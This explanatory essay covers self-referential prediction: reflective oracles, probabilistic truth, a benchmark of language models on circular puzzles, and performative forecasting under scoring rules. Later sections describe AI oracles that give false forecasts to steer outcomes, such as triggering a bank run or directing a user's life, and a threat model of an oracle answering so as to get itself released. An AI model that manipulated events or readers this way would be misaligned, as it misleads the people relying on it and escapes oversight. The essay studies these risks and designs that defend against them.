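*Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (Kusum, 2026) gives an example of what a predictor gains from considering hypotheses about itself. Solomonoff induction is an idealised method that predicts the next bit of a sequence by combining a vast class of hypotheses, giving simpler ones more weight. Suppose every even-numbered bit in a sequence repeats the bit before it, while the odd-numbered bits follow no computable pattern. The ordinary Solomonoff predictor can fail to learn even the repetition, although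 a normalised version succeeds. With a reflective oracle, the predictor belongs to its own class of hypotheses, so the class also contains a hypothesis that gets the even bits right and copies the predictor's own forecasts for the odd ones. The predictor must learn the repetition because it can't do much worse than any hypothesis in its class.

These are theorems about idealised agents. They show that a predictor can hold consistent beliefs about a world that includes itself, but a real system would have to approximate the oracle, and that approximation makes it vulnerable to Contrary.

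### Probabilities in place of truth values

Two years before *Reflective Oracles*, Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász had tried a similar idea on sentences. They worked on it at a workshop of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the mathematics of advanced AI. MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) presented the result as a "loophole" in Tarski's theorem that a language can't contain its own truth predicate. The language can still contain a symbol for the probabilities that a reasoner assigns to the language's sentences, including sentences about those probabilities.

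"Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic" starts with a function P that gives every sentence a probability. P has to be coherent, which means that contradictions get 0, logical truths get 1, and the probability of A is the probability of "A and B" plus that of "A and not B". Ideally, P is also accurate about its own probabilities, so that the sentence "P gives A a probability between a and b" gets probability 1 if and only if it is true.

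*Walkthrough of “Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic”* shows why P can't meet this ideal. Let G be the sentence "The probability of G is less than 1." If P(G) is less than 1, then by the ideal P assigns probability 1 to the statement that P(G) is less than 1. That statement is G, so P(G) is 1. If P(G) is 1, then P assigns probability 1 to the statement that P(G) is less than 1, so by the ideal P(G) is less than 1. Either way there is a contradiction.

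Christiano and his co-authors keep only one direction of the ideal. If P(G) lies strictly between a and b, P must be certain that it does, but they do not require the converse. For example, G could be the sentence "The probability of G is less than 30%."

- If P(G) were 40%, P would be certain that P(G) was above 30%. It would then be certain that G was false, and P(G) would be 0.
- If P(G) were 20%, P would be certain that P(G) was below 30%. It would then be certain of G, and P(G) would be 100%.
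- If P(G) is exactly 30%, neither argument gets started. P is certain that its value lies between 29.99% and 30.01%, and between any closer limits on either side of 30%, but it isn't certain on which side of 30% the value falls.

The probability is therefore 30%. In general, a sentence of this form gets the probability named in it. The existence proof again uses Kakutani's theorem.

An outsider who knows that P(G) is exactly 30% can see that G is false, since 30% isn't less than 30%. P can't incorporate this conclusion, because doing so would change P(G). So the bystander still has an advantage over Jack, but Jack now faces only uncertainty about an infinitely small difference instead of a complete contradiction. Christiano and his co-authors take this as a sign that Tarski's result depends on demanding infinite precision.

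The limit that Löb found also applies, in a new form, to systems that use probabilities. Researchers at MIRI hoped that probabilities might let an AI system trust a successor that reasons in the same way, which proof alone doesn't allow. P can be right about its own probabilities for each individual sentence, but if it assigns probability 1 to the general statement that it meets the weakened condition, a contradiction follows. The title of a later forum post gives a stronger result, *reflective probabilistic logic cannot assign positive probability to its own coherence and an inner reflection principle*.

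The 2013 proof also didn't provide a way to calculate P. Christiano asked whether an explicitly defined distribution could be correct about its own defining formula. *A limit-computable, self-reflective distribution* addresses that question, again using Kakutani's theorem.

### A market that settles near the threshold

*Logical Induction* (2016), by Scott Garrabrant and co-authors, describes a method that does come with an algorithm, although one far too slow for practical use. A **logical inductor** assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and revises them every day, before anyone has proved or refuted the statements. The paper explains the method as a market. A share in a statement pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, and its price is the inductor's probability for the statement. The prices count as good if no trader who follows an efficiently computable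 strategy can make unlimited profits from them while risking only a limited amount.

Traders on this market can also bet on statements about its prices. Suppose a new statement appears each day: "Today's price for this statement will be below 80 cents." If the price is clearly below 80 cents, the statement is true and the share will pay $1, so traders buy and the price rises. If the price is clearly above 80 cents, the share is worthless, so traders sell and the price falls. Once the inductor learns the pattern, the prices settle extremely close to 80 cents. The theorem holds for any threshold p.

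Each statement is still either true or false. It is true on days when the price is just below 80 cents and false on other days. Over many days, the share of true statements keeps coming back towards 80%, so the inductor's 80% matches how often such statements are true.

*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) applies the problem to people. Someone asks you how likely it is that "you will assign probability <80% to this claim at precisely 10am tomorrow". If you are sure at 9:59 that you'll be below 80%, you should be highly confident in the claim, which puts you above 80%. Being sure you'll be above 80% has the opposite effect. You can avoid both only by staying so close to 80% that you can't tell which side you'll be on at 10am.

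This solution depends on requiring traders' orders to vary continuously with the price, so that none of them can buy at 79.99 cents and sell at 80.01. An unrestricted trader would win every day by buying whenever the price was below 80 cents and selling otherwise. The tests in Perdomo's algorithm for public forecasts have the same limitation.

The contradiction returns when answers are rounded. Suppose an oracle that displays whole percentages is asked for the probability that the number it displays will be below 80%. The statement is certainly true if it displays 79% and certainly false if it displays 80%, so neither answer is correct. Adding decimal places only moves the problem to the last digit, because the reader can still see exactly what is displayed. The inductor avoids this problem because no trader can react to differences that small.

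Even when the method works, the person who asks learns little. The answer is 80% because the question contained the number 80. An accurate answer of this kind shows only that the system avoided a contradiction.

### Refusing, and the question that covers refusals

A simpler remedy is to let the system refuse to answer, so that "Will you say no?" no longer forces it to give a false reply. The next question to try is "Will you say no or refuse?"

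| What the system does | Correct answer to "Will you say no?" | Correct answer to "Will you say no or refuse?" |
|---|---|---|
| Says yes | no | no |
| Says no | yes | yes |
| Refuses | no | yes |

If a system refuses to answer "Will you say no?", it hasn't said no, so the correct answer was no. Refusing to answer "Will you say no or refuse?" makes the correct answer yes, because the question also asks about refusing. If the system were given a fourth option, such as "I don't know", the question could be extended to cover that too.

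How much this matters depends on what the refusal means. If the system simply stays silent, it asserts nothing false, but the person doesn't get the correct answer. If the refusal means "This question has no correct answer", it is false for both questions, because each has a correct answer once the system has refused. A safer wording is "Any yes or no I gave to this question would be wrong", which is true for both questions because it describes only the first two rows of the table.

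Questions about truth are harder to deflect than questions about words. Logicians have long considered giving the liar sentence a third status, "neither true nor false". The standard reply is a strengthened liar, "This sentence is not true." If that sentence is neither true nor false, then it isn't true, which is what it states, so it seems to be true.

Saul Kripke's 1975 theory of truth uses the third status systematically. It starts with every sentence unknown and works out values in rounds. A sentence such as "Snow is white" gets its value from the facts, "'Snow is white' is true" gets its value in the next round, and so on. The liar and the truth-teller never get a value because the value of each depends on itself. The draft that MIRI excerpted raises two objections to approaches of this kind. First, the language has no predicate for being undefined, and adding one would bring back the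 strengthened liar. Second, nothing limits how many sentences end up undefined, including many that aren't paradoxes.

The second complaint matters for an oracle that refuses whenever it can't work out an answer step by step. A puzzle whose structure comes from *Phantom Paradoxes* (Bae, 2026) shows why. Ann says that Ben's statement is true. Ben says that Cal's statement is false. Cal says that Ann's statement is false and Ben's is true. Settling Ann's statement requires settling Ben's, which requires settling Cal's, which requires settling Ann's again, so Kripke's rounds never produce a value. Yet checking all eight combinations of true and false finds exactly one consistent solution, in which Ann and Ben are right and Cal is wrong. Similarly, if we keep substituting the right-hand side of x = 2x − 3 for x, we never finish, but x = 3 is still the solution.

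### Whether language models can tell the difference

A system that handles these questions well has to recognise which of them have no consistent answer. Early tests of language models looked at simpler kinds of self-reference. "I am a Strange Dataset" (Tristan Thrush and colleagues, 2024) includes items such as a sentence that makes a claim about its own second-to-last word. Most of the models tested scored close to chance. GPT-4 scored in the 60% range, while untrained people scored around 90%. Most of the dataset's sentences are simply true or false, so the test measured whether a model could inspect a sentence it was reading. The models tested are also several generations old.

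Newer work looks at paradoxes directly. Bae describes two projects from 2026. ParaSuite includes a benchmark that checks whether models can identify and explain the contradictions in paradoxes, and Maikel Leyva's protocol is for interpreting models' answers about the liar and similar sentences. However, a model that responds "paradox" to anything circular would score highly on a benchmark made up entirely of paradoxes.

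*Phantom Paradoxes* tests for that mistake. Bae built 144 sets of puzzles, each with four to six named statements that refer to one another's truth. A model had to classify one statement as true, false, underdetermined (true in some consistent solutions and false in others) or inconsistent (no consistent solution exists). These categories match the report's four reaction patterns for yes-or-no questions, with "underdetermined" for the self-affirming pattern and "inconsistent" for the self-undermining one.

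The main comparison uses 56 sets in which the circular puzzle has exactly one solution, so answering "inconsistent" is always wrong. Each circular puzzle has a twin with the same solution and nearly the same wording. Bae made the twin by replacing the references that close the circle with their values in the solution, so a model can solve it one statement at a time. For example, if Cal's statement depended on Ann's, the twin might put "the constant TRUE" where Cal had mentioned Ann.

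Bae tested four open models, the largest with 70 billion parameters. On average, the models wrongly answered "inconsistent" 31.0 percentage points more often on the circular puzzles than on the twins, with a 95% confidence interval from 25.9 to 36.2.

| Model | Wrongly "inconsistent", circular | Wrongly "inconsistent", twin | Correct, circular | Correct, twin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 62% | 4% | 17% | 71% |
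| Llama-3.2-11B | 55% | 44% | 16% | 38% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 52% | 8% | 30% | 83% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 13% | 1% | 64% | 98% |

The gap varied widely between models. It was 57.1 points for Gemma and 43.8 for the larger Llama, but 11.6 for each of the other two. For one of these, the smaller Llama, the gap wasn't statistically significant. That model also labeled almost half of the non-circular twins inconsistent, so its errors extended well beyond circularity.

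Difficulty alone doesn't explain why models wrongly call circular puzzles "inconsistent". Bae rewrote each puzzle as a list of logical constraints on bits, with the same solution and no mention of truth. The models got only 18% of these versions right, compared with 32% of the circular ones, yet they answered "inconsistent" 36.4 percentage points less often. But the constraint wording seems to make models less likely to answer "inconsistent" even when they should. Among puzzles with no solution, they correctly answered "inconsistent" 64% of the time with the circular wording and 16% with the constraints.

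Unusual text doesn't explain the gap, because every model assigned each circular puzzle a *higher* likelihood, word for word, than its non-circular twin. Bae also compared the circular puzzles with non-circular ones that each model found about equally likely as text, and the gap was 37.1 points. This is weaker evidence than the separate figure suggests, because in 159 of the 171 matches the control was the original twin. Replacing true and false statements with registers that are on or off left the gap in place, at 32.1 points against 29.9, so the word "true" wasn't the cause.

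A smaller set of ordinary-language sentences suggests the same tendency. Qwen correctly called every liar sentence inconsistent and every truth-teller underdetermined. But it also called all eight sentences like "Both are the case: this very sentence is true; this very sentence is false" inconsistent, when they are just false. If such a sentence were true, it would also have to be false, so it can't be true. If it is false, then the two things aren't both the case, and no contradiction arises. Qwen seems to have treated a sentence that contains a contradiction as a sentence that has no consistent truth value.

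Bae also found a direction in each model's internal activations that separates true arithmetic statements from false ones, and measured where the puzzles fell along it just after the model had read the question. For the twins, this readout distinguished true answers from false ones with scores between 0.69 and 0.85, where guessing gives 0.5. For the circular puzzles, it scored between 0.44 and 0.51. Bae interprets this to mean that the models treat a circular truth value they can't settle as a sign of contradiction. The evidence fits but is only correlational, and two other predictions about the models' internals failed. The readout was also near chance for the constraint versions, but the models rarely gave the wrong answer "inconsistent" to those, so an unsettled value isn't enough by itself to cause that error.

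Across all the circular puzzles, the models correctly answered "inconsistent" to 64% of those with no solution, but wrongly gave the same answer to 43% of those with at least one. Individual answers were also unreliable. When Bae reran 256 prompts one at a time instead of in batches, only 175 got the same label, although the average gap between circular puzzles and twins stayed about the same.

The study didn't include frontier models or models trained specially for long reasoning, which may do much better. Its results give no simple rule for extrapolating to them, since the 70-billion-parameter Llama had a much larger gap than the 8-billion-parameter Qwen, the most accurate of the four models. The puzzles also concern statements by named speakers, so they don't show how a model would handle a question about its own reply.

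When rules or specifications refer to one another, Bae suggests restating them as constraints and passing them to a separate solver, because the models did worse when they had to solve the constraints themselves.

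## What a system scored for accuracy will report

An oracle could work out every self-consistent answer to a question and still display one that is not self-consistent, because its choice depends on what its designers reward. Forecasters are usually scored with a **proper scoring rule**, under which a forecaster that cannot affect the outcome scores best by reporting its true belief.

The quadratic rule, or Brier score, is the easiest to work with. The forecaster gives a probability, the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and the forecaster loses the square of the difference between the two. Suppose the chance of rain is 30%. A forecaster who says 30% expects to lose 0.3 × 0.7² + 0.7 × 0.3² = 0.21. Saying 20% raises the expected loss to 0.22, and saying 0% raises it to 0.30.

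Under the logarithmic rule, the forecaster's penalty is −ln of the probability it gave to what happened, so a confident mistake brings a large penalty. Developers use this rule to train language models to predict text. Both rules reward honesty about rain because the forecast doesn't affect the weather.

### A reward for making events predictable

Now suppose that people read the forecast and react, so that the event happens with probability f(p). The expected quadratic loss is

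f(p)(1 − p)² + (1 − f(p))p² = (p − f(p))² + f(p)(1 − f(p)).

The squared gap, (p − f(p))², measures how far the forecast is from the event's true probability. The rest, f(p)(1 − f(p)), measures how unpredictable the event is. It is largest when the event has a 50% chance and zero when the event is certain or impossible. If the forecast doesn't affect the event, this second term is fixed, and the forecaster can reduce its loss only by closing the gap. If it does, the forecaster can also reduce its loss by choosing a forecast that makes the event more predictable.

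For example, an oracle displays the chance p that a restaurant will close within a year. Some diners and suppliers who read it stay away, so the actual chance of closing becomes f(p) = 0.2 + 0.5p. The only self-consistent forecast is 40%.

| Displayed chance | Actual chance of closing | Squared gap | Unpredictability | Quadratic loss | Logarithmic loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20% | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 | infinite |
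| 18% | 29% | 0.01 | 0.21 | 0.22 | 0.64 |
| 40% | 40% | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.67 |
| 100% | 70% | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.30 | infinite |

The quadratic loss simplifies to 0.2 + 0.1p, so the oracle does best by displaying 0%, although one in five restaurants given that forecast will close. The logarithmic rule rules out 0%, because the oracle would take an infinite loss if the restaurant closed. But under that rule the oracle still does best by displaying about 18%, when the real chance of closure is about 29%.

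The newspaper in the earlier poll had no incentive to make the outcome more predictable, because each forecast led to a definite vote share. The self-consistent forecast therefore had a loss of zero.

With a self-undermining question, the same incentive can make an oracle exaggerate. Suppose engineers repair a dam more thoroughly when the forecast is more alarming, so that a displayed chance of failure p (up to 60%) leaves a real chance of 0.3 − 0.5p. The self-consistent forecast is 20%, but the expected quadratic loss is lowest at 27.5%. That forecast misinforms the engineers, but it leads them to make the dam safer, lowering the real chance of failure from 20% to about 16%. The oracle is rewarded for making the outcome more predictable, which can be good or bad for the people involved.

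*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with a bad outcome, in which a newspaper's AI publishes the chance that a bank will suffer a run. If the AI publishes p, the chance of a run becomes f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9), so forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% are all self-consistent. Under the quadratic rule, 10% and 90% each have a loss of 0.09, and 60% has a loss of 0.24. But the report with the lowest loss, 0.054, is 100%, which leads to a run 94.6% of the time. An AI that minimised this loss would give readers a false number and make a run almost certain, when it could have accurately forecast 10%.

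### Why a different scoring rule only partly helps

Every strictly proper scoring rule (one where only an honest report gets the best expected score) gives a forecaster who can change the true probability a reason to move it towards values where the expected score is higher. Let G(p) be the score an honest forecaster expects when the true chance is p, with higher scores better. For any such rule, G curves upward, so it can't be flat, and honest forecasters expect to score better at some probabilities than at others.

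Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, for any strictly proper scoring rule and any forecast strictly between 0% and 100%, some reaction function makes that forecast the only self-consistent one but not the best one to report. This can happen when the event's probability stays close to whatever is forecast. For example, if a forecast of p gives the event a probability of f(p) = 0.025 + 0.95p, only a forecast of 50% is exactly right, and its expected quadratic loss is 0.25. A forecast of 100% makes the event 97.5% likely and has an expected loss of only 0.025.

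They also show that such cases are typical. If f varies smoothly and is drawn at random from a reasonably spread-out distribution, there is zero probability that any forecast strictly between the extremes is both self-consistent and the best report.

For a yes-or-no question, calculus gives the size of the error. When the best report lies strictly between 0 and 1,

p − f(p) = f′(p) × G′(p)/G″(p).

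Here f′(p) is the slope of the reaction, G′(p) is how much the forecaster gains as the event becomes more likely, and G″(p) is how heavily the rule penalizes small misreports. For the quadratic rule, G′(p)/G″(p) is p − 0.5. If each extra point of forecast adds a tenth of a point to the event's chance, and the report that scores best on average is 90%, the event's actual chance is 86%. The error disappears at 50% or when nobody reacts to the forecast.

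Under the quadratic rule, the error is at most half the steepest slope of f, or 25 percentage points for a slope of 0.5. Under the logarithmic rule, it is at most about 0.22 times the steepest slope. The restaurant forecast, with a slope of 0.5 and an error of 11 points, almost reaches this limit. If f is a straight line with a slope above 0.5, the best report under the quadratic rule is always 0% or 100%. As the slope rises further, the largest possible error shrinks because the event's chance follows the forecast more closely.

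#### Two outcomes

A designer who knows a limit on the slope of f can make the error as small as desired by using an exponential curve, G(p) = e^(Kp), and increasing K. The ratio G′(p)/G″(p) in the formula is then 1/K everywhere. With a slope of 0.5 and K = 50, the error is one percentage point.

The drawback is that the penalty for a misreport depends heavily on the true chance. With K = 50, a small misreport is penalized about 4,000 times as much when the true chance is two-thirds as when it is one-half. Oesterheld and colleagues point out that nobody could sensibly pay a human expert this way, and that an AI system trained with such a rule might forecast badly wherever the penalties were small. They prove that every rule with this kind of guarantee has the same defect, and that the defect grows exponentially as the permitted error shrinks.

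The repaired rule also still favours some accurate answers over others. If designers applied it to the chance of a bank run, with a large K, the AI would put the chance of a run near 90%. If they applied it to the chance of *no* run, the AI would put the chance of a run near 10%. The choice between these answers would depend on which outcome the designers labelled "yes", and no longer on accuracy.

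#### Three or more outcomes

With three outcomes, even this repair fails. We can draw every possible forecast as a point in a triangle and G as a landscape above it. The forecaster gains when the true probabilities move uphill. A scoring rule must penalize misreporting enough to cancel that gain, but the penalty is relatively small for a misreport along a contour line, where G stays at the same height. Oesterheld and colleagues construct a reaction in which misreporting along a contour moves the true probabilities uphill, so the gain exceeds the penalty. A yes-or-no forecast has no contour to move along, because its probabilities lie on a single line.

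For instance, suppose three parties are contesting an election and the scoring rule gives the highest scores to forecasts that party A will win. The forecaster might misreport how the remaining probability divides between B and C if doing so would discourage their supporters and help A.

According to the theorem, some error must remain, and for weak reactions it grows at least in proportion to the strength of the reaction. The proof guarantees only a small error, about 0.013 times that strength. The best possible rule might have a much larger error, but the theorem alone doesn't show that forecasts with three outcomes must be badly wrong.

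Simulations give larger figures for the quadratic rule. Oesterheld and colleagues generated 1,000 random straight-line reactions for questions with five outcomes and found the best report for 948 of them. The rest took too long to compute. The distance between the report and the true probabilities averaged 0.100, with a median of 0.076. A forecaster would be off by about 0.1, for example, if it overstated one outcome's probability by seven percentage points and understated another's by seven. The distance between the report and the self-consistent forecast averaged 0.152.

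The errors tended to be larger when the self-consistent forecast was far from giving all five outcomes equal chances. This distance mattered somewhat more than how strongly the world reacted. These simulated forecasters knew f exactly, and the random reactions gave them a lot of influence, so a typical published forecast would presumably have a smaller error.

### Optimal forecasts, stable forecasts and training

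In 2020 Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, with Juan Perdomo and Tijana Zrnic, named the two goals that conflict in the restaurant example. A model is **performatively optimal** if no other model would do better when we judge each model on the data it would produce. A model is **performatively stable** if no other model would do better on the data *that* model produces. Under the quadratic rule, 0% is the optimal forecast for the restaurant and 40% is the stable one. For a forecaster with a strictly proper scoring rule, "stable" and "self-consistent" mean the same thing.

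In one of their examples, a coin's chance of heads starts at 70% with one label and 30% with the other. For each percentage point a forecast is above or below 50%, the true chance moves another 0.2 points in the same direction. The stable forecasts are 75% and 25%, which match the true chances they produce. The optimal forecasts are about 83% and 17%, but they produce true chances of about 77% and 23%. If the labels were two groups of borrowers and heads meant repaying a loan, a lender that minimized its forecasting loss would exaggerate the difference between the groups.

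A lender can approach a stable model by retraining repeatedly if εβ/γ is below 1, the condition described earlier. The 2020 paper shows that every part of the condition matters. For example, if the loss is a straight line instead of a bowl, retraining can jump between 1 and −1 forever, however weakly the data respond. Lenders can also use data from older rounds. Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami (2024), in *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction*, prove that this reaches a stable model for a broader class of problems, and in their tests it did so faster.

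Stable and optimal models are close when the data respond weakly and the loss curves sharply, but not in every case. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) points out that a stable model can have a much higher loss than the optimal one, and develops ways to minimise the loss directly. This makes sense for a company that only wants a low loss, but it would be worse for someone who wants an honest oracle, because some of the improvement can come from steering the outcome.

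Even with the same scoring rule and the same readers, the training method determines which of the two a system approaches. Suppose the oracle currently displays 10% for restaurants like the one above, and 25% of them close when it does. One method treats each recorded outcome as fixed and moves the forecast slightly towards it. Since the outcomes average 25%, the forecast rises, and it keeps rising until it reaches 40%. Another method tries slightly different forecasts and keeps whichever has the lower total loss. A forecast of 9% has a loss of 0.209 and one of 10% has a loss of 0.210, so the forecast falls, eventually to 0%.

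Oesterheld and colleagues sort several common methods in this way:

| Training method | What drives the changes | Where it tends to lead |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent on recorded outcomes | The gap between forecast and outcome, with the outcome held fixed | Self-consistent forecast |
| Repeated retraining | The best fit to the last round's data | Self-consistent forecast |
| Prediction market with many small traders | Each trader's profit, with little power to move the price | Close to a self-consistent forecast |
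| Reinforcement learning with accuracy as the reward | The total score that follows each forecast | Optimal forecast |
| Search over training set-ups | The total score each set-up earns | Optimal forecast |

The methods that lead to self-consistent forecasts need suitable conditions, such as a reaction that isn't too steep. They also provide no useful grounds for choosing between several self-consistent forecasts. In the bank example, retraining ends at 10% if it starts below 60% and at 90% if it starts above.

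The last row of the table is easy to overlook. A team might train every candidate system by the harmless method in the first row, then keep the one with the best record on live questions. If some candidates happen to influence events in ways that make those events easier to predict, the team will tend to select those candidates.

### Would a predictor learn to influence events?

A few points of error in a prediction about a restaurant are a nuisance, but people who worry about oracles have in mind a much more capable system that users trust and ask about everything. Hudson and Treutlein, writing on the Alignment Forum as Rubi and Johannes, argue that any reward for predictability is dangerous in such a system, because human life is fairly chaotic and the most predictable worlds may be ones where everybody is dead or under the control of a hostile AI.

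Abram Demski's short story "The Parable of Predict-O-Matic" (2019) is about a general-purpose prediction machine and an argument over whether it would learn to make self-fulfilling prophecies. Such a machine could learn to do this without searching for such prophecies. Suppose a man often asks the machine what he will do tomorrow, and tends to do what it predicts if he can. His behaviour becomes a little more regular, the machine learns the new pattern, and its next predictions work even better as suggestions. Its predictions gradually come to direct his life, though nobody designed the machine to do that.

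Stuart Armstrong has argued that self-confirming predictions can be arbitrarily bad. For example, a charity appeal might normally raise £10,000, but have a donor who enjoys proving forecasters wrong. If an oracle forecasts £10,000 or more, he gives enough to beat the forecast by £1, up to his entire fortune of £1 million. Forecasts of £10,000 and £500,000 would both be wrong by £1. The only forecast that comes exactly true is £1,010,000, which ruins him. An oracle designed to give only exactly correct forecasts would choose it over a harmless one that was almost right.

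Armstrong calls such outcomes "exotic corners" in *Predicting perverse donors*. He thinks whether a purely predictive AI would lead people into one depends on how self-confirming the strange predictions are compared with ordinary ones, and on whether the AI can explore them well enough to find one that works. The second condition seems easy to meet in the donor example because the equation is simple to solve, but in a real case the AI would have to accurately predict how people would behave in circumstances unlike any in its data.

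The usual reply is that a predictor would have no incentive to do any of this. Developers train it on records of events that happened before it existed, so none of its answers improved its score by changing the world. Even when it is trained on questions whose outcomes are still unknown, gradient descent on the outcomes later recorded does not reward it for influencing them. Some designs are meant to guarantee this, for instance by scoring an oracle only when nobody has read its answer, or by never rewarding a predictor for the effects of what it publishes.

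This is a good argument about what the training rewards, but it doesn't settle what the system learns. Rubi and Johannes call an oracle "consequence-blind" if it ignores the effects of its own answers when it chooses them, which they think would be ideal. Historical data can't show whether a system has this property. One system might predict what will happen once people have read its answer, while another predicts what would happen if it gave no answer. Both would fit the historical data equally well, because their predictions would differ only after people started using them.

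A capable predictor might also find self-fulfilling answers without knowing that it is the one giving them. The forum post *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren’t Always About Self-Awareness* describes a Predict-O-Matic that knows itself only vaguely, from the outside, as a device whose "predictions always seem to come true". If it believed that, it could treat the fact that the device will predict a crash as strong evidence that a crash is coming, and would then predict the crash for that reason.

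*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) lists further ways the incentive could return. A model might learn to search possible predictions for the one with the best expected score. Companies might keep whichever models perform best in use, which selects for influence even if the training doesn't. Developers might also build powerful models by some process other than gradient descent.

The reply rules out one route to manipulation, and developers can check whether they are using that route. The rejoinders concern how a system behaves in situations unlike its training, and so far they rest mostly on thought experiments. They give a reason not to assume that an oracle is consequence-blind, but they don't show how likely it is that an oracle isn't.

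### Making predictors compete

Hudson's own proposal is to remove the incentive by changing how predictors are rewarded. The decision-maker asks for a forecast of what will happen under each available action. If the forecasts affect the world only through the decision, a forecast that assumes a particular decision can't change the outcome it predicts.

With a single predictor, this creates a new problem. Suppose a clinic is choosing between two treatments. Patients recover 50% of the time with treatment A and 25% with treatment B, and only the predictor knows these rates. The clinic will choose the treatment with the better forecast and score only the forecast for that treatment, using the logarithmic rule.

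If the predictor is honest, the clinic chooses A and the predictor's expected loss is 0.69, because a 50% chance is the hardest to predict. If the predictor falsely says that A works only 20% of the time, the clinic chooses B. The predictor forecasts B accurately, and its expected loss falls to 0.56. Half as many patients recover, and the clinic never finds out that the forecast for A was false. Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm proved in 2010 that no scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike can prevent this for a single predictor if the clinic always takes the action that looks best.

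Hudson's solution is to use two or more predictors and reward each one with its own score minus the average score of the others. The rewards always add up to zero. An easy-to-predict treatment raises every predictor's score equally, so a predictor gains nothing by steering the clinic towards it.

The clinic also has to judge each treatment by the most favourable forecast that anyone gives for it. Here is how that works with two predictors, Xena and Yusuf:

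- If both say that A works only 20% of the time, the clinic chooses B and both get zero. But Xena could tell the truth about A. The clinic would then choose A, and she would gain 0.22 at Yusuf's expense.
- If Yusuf exaggerates and says that B works 60% of the time, the clinic chooses B. Xena can give the true figure for B and gain 0.25.
- If both tell the truth, neither can gain by changing anything.

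Hudson proves that in every Nash equilibrium, the clinic chooses the treatment it would choose if it knew the truth, and every predictor is honest about that treatment. He also proves that among scoring rules that treat all outcomes alike, all actions alike and all predictors alike, only zero-sum rules can achieve this. Developers are therefore unlikely to create the right incentives by accident.

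The guarantee of honesty is weaker for treatments the clinic rejects. Predictors gain nothing by lying about them, but small lies carry no penalty. The clinic can get strict honesty about several treatments by choosing among them at random, and it only has to include treatments it would be willing to use. That could matter to developers who want to train another AI system on forecasts about actions that nobody took.

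Hudson tested the idea in a small simulated world with eight actions and eight outcomes. He deliberately used training that rewarded models for influencing the decision. A model trained alone became very accurate about whichever action the decision-maker chose, but its accuracy across all actions improved early and then fell sharply. The decision-maker's results stopped improving at the same point. With zero-sum training, both kinds of accuracy rose and the results kept improving.

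Zero-sum training also reduced manipulation in models that had already learned it. One version randomly switched off parts of a single model's network to produce two slightly different predictions, which then competed. This reduced manipulation faster and further than simply removing the reward for influence. Hudson suspects this was because the decision-maker tried a wider range of actions during training. The experiments show that the method can remove an incentive the experimenter put there, but not how often that incentive would arise by itself.

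The theorems assume that every predictor knows the true probabilities. Real predictors would have different information and make different mistakes. If Yusuf honestly but wrongly believes that B works 60% of the time, the clinic's optimistic rule makes the clinic act on his mistake. Averaging the forecasts would reduce the effect of such errors. But with three or more predictors, Hudson's guarantee for averaging holds only if groups of predictors can coordinate to correct a false forecast, or if the clinic sometimes leaves out a predictor at random.

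The list of actions also has to cover every way a forecast could affect the outcome. Hudson's example is a professor who asks for a forecast about each nearby restaurant but doesn't specify what he will order, so the predictor could still influence his choice of dish. He can avoid this by asking about individual dishes, and Hudson shows that even a very long list needs only a few comparisons. Listing every action is much harder for a published share-price forecast, where the relevant "action" is the combined response of thousands of traders whom nobody controls.

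## Asking for the answer that would hold if nobody read it

Armstrong and O'Rourke proposed a **counterfactual oracle**, which can earn a reward only when software destroys its answer before anyone can read it. People still read most of its answers. Unlike Hudson's zero-sum rewards, this design doesn't need a list of every action through which a forecast might change the outcome.

Armstrong and O'Rourke assume a worst case in which the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent, it would get its highest possible reward by escaping, and at least one of its possible answers would lead somebody to release it. If nobody ever read its answers, the oracle would have no reason to give an answer meant to get itself released, but it would also be useless. The design therefore destroys only a few randomly chosen answers.

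Suppose the newspaper in the earlier poll uses an oracle of this kind:

1. The newspaper asks what share of the vote candidate A will get, and names the official count as the source for the result.
2. The oracle produces its answer.
3. A random draw decides whether to destroy the answer, which Armstrong and O'Rourke call an **erasure**. Say the chance of this is 1%.
4. If there is no erasure, the oracle gets a reward of zero and the software switches it off. Only then does the newspaper see the answer.
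5. If there is an erasure, no person ever sees the answer. The software stores it, waits for the count, and rewards the oracle according to how close it came.

The reward is

R = I_E × S(F, o),

where F is the quantity in question, o is the oracle's answer, S is a proper scoring rule, and I_E is 1 if there is an erasure and 0 otherwise. The expected reward is therefore the probability of an erasure multiplied by the score the oracle expects *given* an erasure. After an erasure the answer has no readers, so it can't affect F through them, and the oracle is in the position of someone forecasting rain. It does best by reporting E(F | E), the expected value of F given that nobody reads the answer. It has to answer before the draw, so it gives the same answer whether or not people will read it.

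In the poll, that answer is 60%. A forecast of 57.1% would be correct if published, but it would lose points because only unpublished forecasts are scored, and A gets 60% when no forecast appears. An escape message would earn nothing either, because the reward is fixed at zero if people read the message, and nobody reads it if there is an erasure.

The design also removes the choice between several self-consistent answers. For the charity appeal with the contrary donor, the counterfactual oracle predicts £10,000, the amount the appeal would raise if nobody saw a forecast. The donor then brings the total to £1 above the forecast and keeps his fortune.

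Armstrong and O'Rourke can even use a reward for predictability. They describe a question that asks for the most likely outcome and its probability, scored by a rule that favours confident, correct answers. An ordinary oracle could raise its score by making some outcome more likely. An oracle whose answer is erased before anyone reads it cannot do this, so it does best by naming the outcome that was already most likely.

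The proof requires F to be independent of the answer once there has been an erasure. "Will your answer to this question be no?" fails that condition because the oracle has still given an answer, even though it was erased. "Will anyone read the word 'no' from you today?" meets it if it is the day's only question, because nobody reads anything after an erasure. The oracle therefore maximises its reward by answering no, but 99 times in 100 somebody reads that answer and is misinformed.

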